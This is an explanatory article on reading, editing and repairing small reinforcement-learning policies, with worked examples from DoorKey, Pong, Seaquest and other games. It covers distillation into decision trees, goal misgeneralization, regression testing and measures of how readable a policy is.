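# Inspecting, Editing and Repairing Small Learned Agents, and How Far This Scales

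## What a small learned agent is, and what inspecting, editing and repairing it mean

A learned agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, using a decision rule learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Game-playing programs and simulated robots are the usual research examples. In most learned agents, the rule is stored in a neural network of thousands to billions of numbers, and people judge it by running the agent and recording its score. Some agents are small enough that a person or a program can also read how they decide, change one part and test the result, much as a programmer debugs code. This work draws on reinforcement learning, software engineering and interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained models. How much of it carries over to larger agents is an open question, and the answer depends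 on what "larger" means.

### Agents, policies and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may describe only part of the world's state, and picks an action. The world then changes, partly because of that action, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations (and memory, if the agent has any) to actions. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during that run.

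Reinforcement learning trains a policy network by letting it act, then adjusting its parameters so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more probable. PPO, a widely used method described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), alternates between running the policy and making several rounds of these updates. Its clipping rule removes the gain from changing an action's probability by more than about 20 percent at a time. The training loop doesn't record why an action became more probable. It rewards only behaviour, so any internal rule that produces well-rewarded behaviour can survive.

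The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page documents a small world of the kind researchers use. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick something up or toggle a door. The other two of its seven actions do nothing. It sees a 7 by 7 grid of tiles, each described by three numbers, one of which gives a door's state as open, closed or locked. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure.

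### The forms a small policy can take

The simplest form is a table that lists an action for each possible observation. Suppose a program reduces the DoorKey view to two state features, meaning named quantities that stand in for the raw input: whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is open, closed or locked. The table then has six rows, and a reader can check every one. A table over the raw view is impractical because its 147 numbers have far too many combinations to list. Even a complete table shows only what the agent does in each case, not which features mattered.

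A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in leaves, each with an action. Someone who wants to know why the agent turned left only has to follow the one path that led to that action. A tree program is the same tree written as nested if-else statements.

Programs can also contain arithmetic. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a job-scheduling policy whose rules use a weighted sum of several measurements to choose a standard heuristic. One rule weights the number of available operations by +1.20 and the variability of their durations by −1.84. If the total is positive, the rule favours the jobs with the most work remaining. A reader can tell from the signs alone that this heuristic applies when many operations are available and their durations are similar.

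A learned agent's policy can be just a few lines of arithmetic. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) print a policy for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each of three lines computes a score for one action from the car's position and velocity, and the car takes the action with the highest score. The whole policy has nine coefficients. Near the bottom of the valley (position −0.5), it pushes left whenever the velocity is below about −0.009 and right at nearly every other velocity, so the car mostly pushes the way it is already rolling. All the coefficients are visible, but none means much by itself, so it takes some algebra to work out this behavior from them.

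A small neural network has the same problem on a larger scale. The sample network in OpenAI's chapter has two hidden layers of 64 units. Connected to the 147 numbers of the DoorKey view and to seven actions, it would hold 14,087 weights, the fixed numbers that training sets. For each observation it also computes activations, temporary numbers that pass from layer to layer. A reader can print all of them, but they are unlabeled. In this field, "small" also covers much larger networks, such as the maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. That network is tiny compared with a language model, but still too large to understand by reading its numbers one by one. Simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out a policy's action by hand, depends on the policy's size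 as well as its form.

### A worked repair

Take an invented agent in a simplified DoorKey world. It receives the two state features above, and each "go to" in its policy stands for a short path-finding routine that issues the turns and steps. Every training level began with the door locked. The resulting policy has four rules, which the computer checks from the top, acting on the first that applies:

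```
1. if not has_key:     go to the key and pick it up
2. if door == open:    go to the green square
3. if has_key:         go to the door and toggle it
4. otherwise:          turn left
```

On a training level, the agent fetches the key (rule 1), opens the door (rule 3) and walks through to the square (rule 2). It uses 20 of the 100 allowed steps and gets a return of 0.82, the highest possible for that layout.

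Inspection means finding out how a policy chooses actions by examining its contents, not only its behaviour. Inspecting the four-rule policy takes a minute and shows that rule 1 doesn't test the door. If the door is already open, the agent will still go to fetch a key it doesn't need, and if the level has no key, it will never make progress. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that importance maps highlight the inputs that affect a decision but don't show how the policy uses them. Such a map of the four-rule policy would correctly highlight the key and the door, but it wouldn't reveal the missing test.

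An edit is a deliberate change to a chosen part of a policy, made without retraining the whole. This fault needs one line:

```
1. if not has_key and door == locked:    go to the key and pick it up
```

With an open door the agent now heads straight for the green square and arrives in 10 steps where it used to need 19.

A repair is an edit made to remove an observed fault and checked by testing. The tester checks that the fault is gone and that behaviour which worked before the edit still works. The second check is called a regression test. For this, the tester reruns every kind of level that the old policy could finish, including levels where the door is closed but not locked. On those levels the old policy took a detour but finished, whereas the edited policy turns left on the spot until time runs out.

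The cause is rule 3, which tests whether the agent has the key when it should test whether the door is shut. Before the edit, rule 1 always sent the agent to the key, so the agent already held it by the time rule 3 was checked, and the mistake did no harm. After the edit, an agent without a key can stand before a closed door, where rules 1 to 3 don't apply and rule 4 does. A side effect is an unintended change in behaviour caused by an edit, and this one exposed a fault that had been in the policy from the start. Changing the condition in rule 3 to `door != open` fixes the fault, and also means that rule 4 can never apply.

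| Door at the start | Return, original policy | Return, rule 1 edited | Return, rules 1 and 3 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked (as in training) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Open | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Closed, not locked | 0.82 | 0 | 0.90 |

The regression test comes from software engineering, where it is routine. *Regression Testing in Remote and Hybrid Software Teams* (2026) ranks it among the most resource-intensive phases of development because teams must repeatedly run large sets of tests. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) turns the idea into an exact scoring rule for training a model that fixes programs. A fix scores 1 if it passes the test that used to fail and every test that the old program passed, and 0 otherwise. The edit to rule 1 alone would score 0.

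The check is harder for agents, since returns vary from run to run and a fault may lower them only slightly. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, cut branches from tree policies and rerun the policy after each batch of cuts. They keep the cuts only if the average return is no more than a set amount below the previous version's and no lower than a fixed floor. In one run, this reduced a policy for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. Whether the test catches a fault depends on the mix of levels used to compute the average. If 98 levels in 100 had a locked door, one an open door and one a closed door, the edit to rule 1 would lower the four-rule policy's mean return from 0.820 to 0.813, and would pass with a tolerance of one percent.

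A language model that edits a policy can break good policies more often than it makes precise fixes. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts 1,000 revision episodes on CartPole by what the edit did. With one baseline method, the edit broke a near-optimal policy in 18.6 percent of episodes and made a pinpoint fix in 6.8 percent. The paper's own method, in which a critic model uses records of the policy's runs, reduced the breakages to 2.1 percent.

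Retraining also has side effects, which are more diffuse. *AeroRSI* (2026), on aerial agents that navigate by images and language, reports that a policy trained only on repairs drifts in states that needed no repair, because it repeats patterns from the repairs, such as frequent turns, during the rest of the flight. Its remedy is to add states from successful flights to the training data, with the current policy's own actions as the targets. An edit avoids this kind of drift by leaving every other line unchanged, although the problem with rule 3 shows that those lines can still start to behave differently.

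### Why reading can reveal a wrong goal when the score cannot

The detour for a useless key is a mild case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and went to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Their Keys and Chests maze is closer to the door-and-key case. Only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. Agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys were tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. They collected every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were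 useless.

An agent that breaks down in a new situation shows a failure of capability, which is a different fault. The invented agent shows both faults, since its original policy competently fetches a key it does not need and its half-repaired policy spins in front of a closed door. Langosco and colleagues measure the distinction by comparing how probable a run is under a goal-directed agent with how probable it is under an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and then got stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system and requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting. In that paper, "goal" describes behaviour, so a system can have a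 goal without any internal representation of it, as the four-rule policy does.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state exactly why the training score can miss this. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ a proxy, an unintended goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. Let $V$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

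$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Training on such a level never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. Locked-door levels are like this, which is why the top row of the table shows 0.82 for three different policies.

Including a few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one may not prevent misgeneralization. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that fails only on these levels loses at most α in average return. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept this one. In grid-world experiments with ordinary training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw misgeneralization in two of three environments until about 10 percent of levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1 percent was enough to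 prevent it.

Reading the policy avoids this problem because the missing test in rule 1 is visible whatever levels the agent has met. A reader could likewise see that a known Pong policy relies on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. To address the problem in training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had an adversary choose levels on which the agent's return fell furthest short of the best achievable. This prevented misgeneralization in many cases where ordinary training did not. Their method requires an adversary that can find or build distinguishing levels, and a correct reward in those levels. Reading requires neither, but it does require a legible policy and a reader who knows what the rule should be. Readers also miss problems, and the one in the example caught rule 1 but overlooked rule 3, two lines below.

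### Four kinds of complexity

Whether inspecting, editing or repairing works on an agent depends on its complexity, which here covers at least four things that can vary separately.

A policy's size is the number of rules, leaves or weights it has, and it is a poor guide to how difficult the task is. Ringer and Tokic produced their trees by distillation, which means training a simpler policy to imitate a more complex one, and allowed up to 1,024 leaves. The CartPole tree grew far larger than the task needed, and pruning later reduced it to six leaves.

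The number and kind of inputs also matter. The submarine game Seaquest yields 172 state features, which Kohler and colleagues cut to 54 for their tree programs by dropping the ones that never change. They also note that if the features leave out the oxygen level, the agent cannot learn to act on it. An editor working with the same features cannot add a rule about oxygen either, because a rule can only test quantities that the policy receives.

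The length of a task matters because some situations arise only late. In a grid world by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes, so "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while monsters are present" produced nearly the same behavior. In 200-step tests, the monsters were often all destroyed, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. Testing an edit only on short runs can likewise miss problems that appear later.

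Finally, agents differ in how much their parts depend on one another. Rule 3 worked only because of what rule 1 did. In networks, the dependence is often duplication. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (layers of the network's internal grid of activations) that track the cheese their maze agent looks for, and evidence of further cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not located, so changing one channel leaves the others working. Size does not determine how dependent the parts are. Anyone can change one row of a thousand-row table without disturbing the rest, but a correct one-line edit to the four-rule agent left it turning in place in front of an unlocked door.

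## Converting a trained network into a short program and editing the program

The four-rule agent was easy to repair because its policy was already a program. Most trained agents start out as networks, so anyone who wants to edit one line by line first needs a program that behaves the same way. Distillation can produce one by training a decision tree to imitate the network. It makes sense to train a network first because networks are much easier to train than trees. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) attributes the advantage of networks to this ease of training rather than to a greater capacity to represent policies. If this is right, a tree can often represent a policy that it could not have learned without a network to imitate.

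### Copying the network's decisions

A tree fitted to a record of the states a network visits and the actions it chooses tends to copy the network badly. Sooner or later the tree makes a mistake and reaches a state that the network never visited. It has no examples from there, so it makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that if a student errs with probability ε in the states its teacher visits, its extra loss over an episode of T steps can grow as T²ε. With one error per hundred steps and episodes of 100 steps, that comes to 100, as bad as failing at every step.

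Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects examples in the places where the student actually ends up:

1. Let the network play, and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a student to these records.
3. Let the student play, and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up which action the network would have taken in each of those states, and add these pairs to the records.
5. Fit a new student to everything collected so far, and return to step 3.

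After a set number of rounds, the student that performs best in testing becomes the final policy. The performance loss now grows as uTε, where u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause and ε is the student's error rate in the states it visits. If the teacher could recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small, but if one mistake can end the episode, u can be as large as T, and the new guarantee is then no better than the old one.

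Balancing a pole is a task of this kind. While the pole is nearly upright, a push in either direction does little harm, but when it is about to fall, the wrong push loses everything that would have followed. Plain DAgger counts both errors equally. Bastani and colleagues changed this with Q-DAgger, which weights each state by how much a wrong action there could cost:

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{*}(s,a)$$

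Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ onwards when the network chooses the actions, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the expected reward if action $a$ is taken first and the network chooses every action after that. Suppose $V^{*}$ is 100 both when the pole is upright and when it is falling. If the worst push reduces the expected reward to 98 in the upright state and 5 in the falling state, the weights are 2 and 95. Some networks, such as those trained with PPO, output only the probability of each action, so the logarithm of that probability is used in place of $Q^{*}$.

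Bastani and colleagues built a small artificial world to show why counting a policy's disagreements with its teacher can mislead. In it, a policy that disagrees with the teacher in a single state gets no reward, while one that disagrees almost everywhere gets nearly the maximum.

The full extraction algorithm, VIPER, runs the DAgger loop but draws each round's training examples with probability proportional to these weights. It then fits a tree with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down, choosing at each node the test that best separates the examples. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for pole balancing.

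The weighting may not help in every setting. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues compared the two methods on the standard version of Pong and found that trees of the same size scored about the same on average. They suggest several possible reasons, including that their PPO teacher gave poor estimates of $Q^{*}$ and that their trees used a richer kind of test. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees do not make the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

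### Printing a tree as a program

VIPER was designed to produce trees that a computer could verify, so hundreds of nodes were acceptable. INTERPRETER (Kohler et al., 2024) aims for programs that a person can read and edit. It collects examples with DAgger or Q-DAgger in ten rounds of 10,000 steps each, and in every round it fits a tree with a fixed maximum number of leaves. A tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes, so a cap of 32 leaves allows at most 63 nodes. INTERPRETER keeps the best of the ten trees, writes it as a tree program in Python and merges redundant branches. This takes a few minutes, mostly spent running the game.

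The programs stay short because their tests can compare two features with each other. An ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold, for example whether the paddle's height is below 0.4. In Pong, the agent needs to know whether the paddle is above or below the ball. On a chart of paddle height against ball height, the boundary between those cases is a diagonal line. Single-feature tests can only draw horizontal and vertical lines, so a tree limited to them has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and each step needs more nodes. INTERPRETER also gives CART the difference between every pair of features, so a single test of "paddle height minus ball height" draws the diagonal exactly. Such tests are called oblique. Subtracting an object's previous position from its current one likewise gives its speed.

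In Kohler and colleagues' Atari experiments, no tree with single-feature tests came close to the network's score. VIPER's Pong tree succeeded with such tests, but it received the ball's velocity as an input and still needed 769 nodes.

Some of the differences that these programs test mean nothing to a reader, however. The program that INTERPRETER produced for the submarine game Seaquest, for example, includes a test that subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's height. In another experiment, Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies fixed amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting, into a program. The program chose the same amounts as the expert every time, but a reader would struggle to find the expert's rule in it because it never tests the date alone, only quantities such as nitrogen minus days since planting.

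Programs of 16 nodes outscored their networks on classic control tasks and on the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Programs of 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but no program of up to 64 nodes matched the network on Tennis. In simulated robot tasks, the programs matched the networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control the two-legged Walker2d or the one-legged Hopper.

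Larger trees have had mixed results on the robot tasks. Ringer and Tokic used INTERPRETER's distillation to make trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their Walker2d tree averaged 1,815 against the network's 3,917, and even on HalfCheetah the tree reached only 5,023 against 8,898. They think the cap on leaves probably caused the gap. Each leaf gives one fixed set of joint forces, whereas a network can vary the forces smoothly, so a tree needs many leaves to imitate it closely. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree came within about 4 percent of its network's score, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

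### Editing Seaquest: one rule at the top

People were editing distilled trees before INTERPRETER. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and a verification program found a case in which the tree lost. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region, and a second verification run found no remaining failures.

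Kohler and colleagues made the same kind of edit to their Seaquest program, but for a different reason. The game's manual tells players to rescue divers, while the reward that the agent receives comes from killing enemies and not from bringing divers to the surface. Both the network and its 32-node copy therefore left the divers they had collected underwater. The edit is one rule placed above everything else:

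```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The edit raised the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. The new rule comes first, so it overrides the rest of the program whenever its condition holds, even if a shark is directly above. A regression test would also have to check how well the submarine still fights and survives.

The reward caused this fault, so further training on the same reward would not have removed it. Distilling the network again would bring the fault back, because the labels come from the network's actions. Once edited, the program is a separate policy that someone has to maintain.

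The alternative to editing a program is to correct the reward and retrain the agent, which has its own side effects. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried this in several games. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo should climb to her child, agents earned more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. An extra reward for moving towards the child produced agents that completed the level. In Skiing, they first added a reward based on the skier's distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again. Someone editing a program can write the desired behaviour directly, without having to guess what a new reward will encourage.

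### Editing Pong: the opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong fault mentioned earlier by reading a decision tree. Their agents, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), make decisions in stages that a person can inspect. One stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The next computes relations between objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network then learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER converts it into a tree.

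In one Pong position, the path through the tree depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. This happened because the computer opponent follows the ball up and down with a short delay, so its paddle's height is almost as good a guide as the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and measured a correlation of 99.6 percent between the two heights. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal.

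To confirm the fault, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps had not revealed the fault, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler test called LazyEnemy. A small piece of code reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but an agent that relies on watching the opponent can no longer play well.

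Delfosse and colleagues repaired their agents by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again from the start. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 before, and could also play with the opponent hidden. Kohler and colleagues repaired their program without any training. It has six conditional statements, and the opponent appears in only one of them, shown here in simplified form:

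```
if ball_x <= 0.05:
    if enemy_y <= 0.25:  press LEFT     # the edit puts ball_y here
    else:                press RIGHT
```

In this game, LEFT moves the paddle down and RIGHT moves it up. When the program used the ball's height instead of the opponent's, it scored as well as before in ordinary Pong, and its score no longer dropped sharply against the lazy opponent.

Both repairs produce a policy that ignores the opponent. The edit changes one variable name, while retraining a SCoBot took 7.5 hours on average across the games tested. But to hide the opponent and retrain, a person only needs to know that the agent should not use it. To edit the program, they have to find every place where it uses the opponent, which is easy in six statements and much harder in a tree of 769 nodes.

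The edit also kept the old threshold of 0.25, although distillation had set that number for a different quantity. This probably worked because the two heights almost always agree, so the change made little difference in ordinary play. If the heights had been less closely correlated, the editor would have had to find and test a new threshold, whereas retraining adjusts all such numbers automatically.

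Hiding the opponent could in principle make an agent play worse, because a good player might want to aim away from the opponent. But Delfosse and colleagues found that the retrained agents won with steep shots that the opponent could hardly reach. VIPER's Pong tree, whose features described only the ball and the player's own paddle, still scored a perfect 21. Those features ruled out the shortcut six years before anyone described it.

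A readable policy does not by itself prevent such faults. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. SCoBots' scores fell the least of all the agents, by about 20 percent overall, but they still fell by 30 percent or more on 6 of 15 games. Human players mostly improved under the same 15 changes.

### Editing Tennis: joining two programs

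Atari Tennis resembles Pong, except that the players also move up and down the court and can be on either side of the net. Kohler and colleagues extracted one 32-node program for when the agent is above the net and another for when it is below. A single test compares the two players' vertical positions and selects the matching program. The combination outscored both the single 32-node program and the single 64-node one.

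The 64-node tree could have contained the same top-level test, since the difference between the players' positions was among the features. But CART picks each test for its immediate benefit, so it can miss a split that helps only after further splits below it. Here a person who knew the game probably supplied structure that the algorithm had missed. This change was more than an ordinary edit, since it required two new rounds of distillation. It was also the only one of the three changes that addressed a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

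### What the features leave out

All these programs depend on features that are supplied to them. In the Atari experiments, the OCAtari tool reads every object's position from the game's memory, which gives nearly perfect coordinates that no camera-based system would match. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse detector by hiding 5 percent of objects and adding an error of about three pixels to the positions. Agents that used a small network to choose actions tolerated these errors in every game except Kangaroo.

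Trees depend on their inputs more than networks do, because an ordinary tree cannot work out a distance from two positions and a network can. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the ready-made relations from the inputs, the tree-based agents got worse in six of nine games, while agents with a network got clearly worse in only one.

Some missing features are harder to supply than Seaquest's oxygen level. In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the walls as background. A program that receives only the positions of the player, the ghosts and the dots cannot determine whether a path is open. Adding every wall's coordinates would help little, because it is clumsy to plan a route with if-else tests. Delfosse and colleagues suggest supplying the output of a path-finding algorithm as a feature.

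Adding every feature that might matter can take too much memory. INTERPRETER uses the differences between pairs of features, so the number of differences grows with the square of the number of features. Seaquest's full list of features gives 14,706 pairs. At eight bytes per number, 100,000 recorded steps would take up almost 12 gigabytes. With the full lists, INTERPRETER ran out of memory while fitting the trees in Seaquest, Kangaroo and Space Invaders. The shortened list for Seaquest gives only 1,431 pairs, but Kohler and colleagues warn that dropping constant features may not be enough elsewhere.

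Another option is to let a network produce the features. *ReShap* (2026) distils Atari agents into trees that test 16 quantities computed by a convolutional network, labelled only F1 to F16. Its trees for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, use position, speed, angle and leg contact, so their tests are easy to understand. The Atari trees have the same form, but a reader cannot tell what a threshold on F7 means or what changing it would do. They can still show some simple behaviour. For one training method, the tree shrank to a single leaf in both Atari games, which shows that the agent always pressed the same button.

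Named features do not guarantee a short program. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes decision trees built on 50 features, with about 1,800 tests per agent at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

### Policies with memory

A tree maps the current observation to an action. Adding previous positions as features lets the Atari programs detect motion, but these features cover only the last moment. An agent that saw a key some time ago and has since turned away needs a longer memory. Recurrent networks have one because they keep a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and update it at every step. The natural short program for a recurrent policy is a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states and a table of which state follows which.

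*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains how to extract a state machine from a network. The machine's first state is the network's hidden state before any input. From there, the procedure feeds in each possible symbol and records each resulting hidden state as a new state, with a transition leading to it. It then repeats this from the new states. If two input sequences lead to the same hidden state, they share one state in the machine, because the network will respond identically to whatever follows. For a network that reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd, the procedure ends with two states, "even" and "odd", if the network has learned the task cleanly. An editor could then change the output attached to a state or redirect a transition.

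In practice, hidden states are rarely exactly equal. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) handles this either by grouping hidden states that lie close together or by changing the training so that the network's transitions gradually become all-or-nothing. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead records what the network observes and does. One of its two methods then applies Alergia, a standard algorithm for learning state machines, to those records. The resulting machines may choose actions at random with set probabilities, and they match the network as closely as possible on the recorded runs.

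As with trees, the extracted machine is a separate object from the original network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* proves facts about its extracted machines and notes that these hold for the networks only under additional conditions. This is acceptable for anyone who plans to run the extracted machine, but it matters a great deal to someone who extracts a machine to understand a network that stays in use.

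### Trees learned without a network to imitate

One way to avoid the losses from copying a network into a tree is to train the tree directly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) had already pointed out that distillation gives a poor policy whenever a tree is a poor fit for what the network does. Direct training is difficult because a tree's tests are all-or-nothing. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no decision, so there is no signal to guide the gradual adjustments used to train networks.

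*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training decision trees with PPO. Each test in the tree subtracts a threshold from one feature, passes the result through a smooth S-shaped curve and rounds it to 0 or 1. The agent acts on the rounded values, so it is an ordinary tree throughout training. To adjust the thresholds, the training step ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve. A network estimates future rewards during training but is not part of the finished policy. Because a change near the top of a tree can redirect everything below it, SYMPOL collects increasing amounts of experience between updates as training goes on.

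The table gives average returns from the tests by Marton and colleagues. In LavaGap, a grid world like DoorKey, the agent has to get past a strip of lava.

| Task | Network | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| DoorKey | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
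| LavaGap (larger version) | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.953 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 60 and 292 for the distilled trees. The improvement is large on Pendulum and LavaGap, but distillation loses almost nothing on DoorKey. Every tree performs much worse than the network on LunarLander.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to distillation, because the distilled trees used single-feature tests and a fixed depth. Ringer and Tokic also pruned a 1,024-leaf tree for a version of LunarLander with continuous controls. They cut the branches that the agent visited least first, and halved any batch of cuts that failed their check on the return. At 32 leaves, or 63 nodes, the tree still averaged 206, which was 78 percent of the network's return. The task and the teacher differ slightly from those of Marton and colleagues, but the result suggests that a small distilled tree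 can land the spacecraft if it is pruned from a large one. The returns varied widely from run to run, and the tree did worse at 126 leaves than at 32, so it matters where the pruning stops. The pruning also leaves a record of each accepted cut and the return measured after it, much like a software change history.

Other researchers search for good small trees by calculation. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) uses templates to reason about whole sets of trees at once. Such methods need an explicit model of the environment, which Atari games and most robots do not come with.

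The main advantage of direct training for inspection is that people can read the same policy that training produced. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) makes the same argument, noting that after distillation people read a different policy from the one that training optimised. Marton and colleagues show the benefit on DistShift, a grid world in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL solved it every time, but its tree tested only whether the square to the agent's left was empty and whether there was lava ahead. The agent had learned to follow the wall without checking where the goal was.

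When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had predicted from reading the tree. Agents with network policies failed in the same way, but this was hard to foresee from their weights. Instead of repairing the tree by hand, the researchers trained a new one with the goal and the lava in random places, and the new tree included a test for the goal.

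## How large a policy a person can still read

People found the faults in the Pong and DistShift policies by reading short trees. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree uses the same kind of if-else tests but has 9,757 nodes. A person could follow any one of its decisions without understanding how it controls the robot in general.

### One decision and the whole policy

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. He points out that this could refer to the total size of the model or to the computation needed for one output. The two grow together in an ordinary network, where every decision uses every weight, but a tree's total size can grow faster than the computation needed for one output because each decision uses only one path.

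Doubling the number of leaves in a balanced tree adds one test to each path. VIPER's Pong tree has 769 nodes and therefore 385 leaves, so if it were balanced, a decision would take about nine tests. The HalfCheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, and if it were balanced, a decision would take about 13 tests.

Each of those tests is easy to understand, but its effect depends on the tests above it. A test of the ball's height at the ninth level applies only to states that had particular results on the previous eight tests. The same feature may appear in dozens of other branches with a different threshold in each. A reader who wanted to know when the Pong tree moves the paddle up would have to collect every path that ends in that action and work out what the paths have in common. Someone editing the tree needs to do the same, because changing one test can affect every state that reaches it.

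Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable by nature, and that a deep tree or a long list of rules may be less transparent than a compact network. He doesn't define the "reasonable time" a person should need to work through a model, but suggests that the limits of human cognition narrow the disagreement to several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range for anyone choosing a maximum tree size.

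### Measuring readability without readers

Most researchers keep a policy readable by limiting its size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, caps the depth of its standard trees to keep them simulatable, meaning that a person can work through them by hand. Ringer and Tokic measure size by the number of leaves. Neither measure works for comparing a tree with a network, which has no leaves.

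In 2025, Kohler and colleagues proposed a common scale. They first "unfold" each policy by rewriting it as a Python program that spells out every operation and performs them one at a time. A policy stored as a software object may appear as a single line that calls a prediction function. The unfolded version shows the sums and comparisons behind that call, as in the nine-coefficient MountainCar policy. They then measure the average time the program needs to choose one action and the program's size in bytes, which correspond to Lipton's two meanings.

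Without unfolding, the timings mostly reflect the software that runs the policy. In the 2024 tests by Kohler and colleagues, a 64-node Pong tree took about 204 microseconds per action in a standard machine-learning library and about 10 as a plain program. In the 2025 experiments, policies of the same type but very different sizes got almost the same readability score before unfolding.

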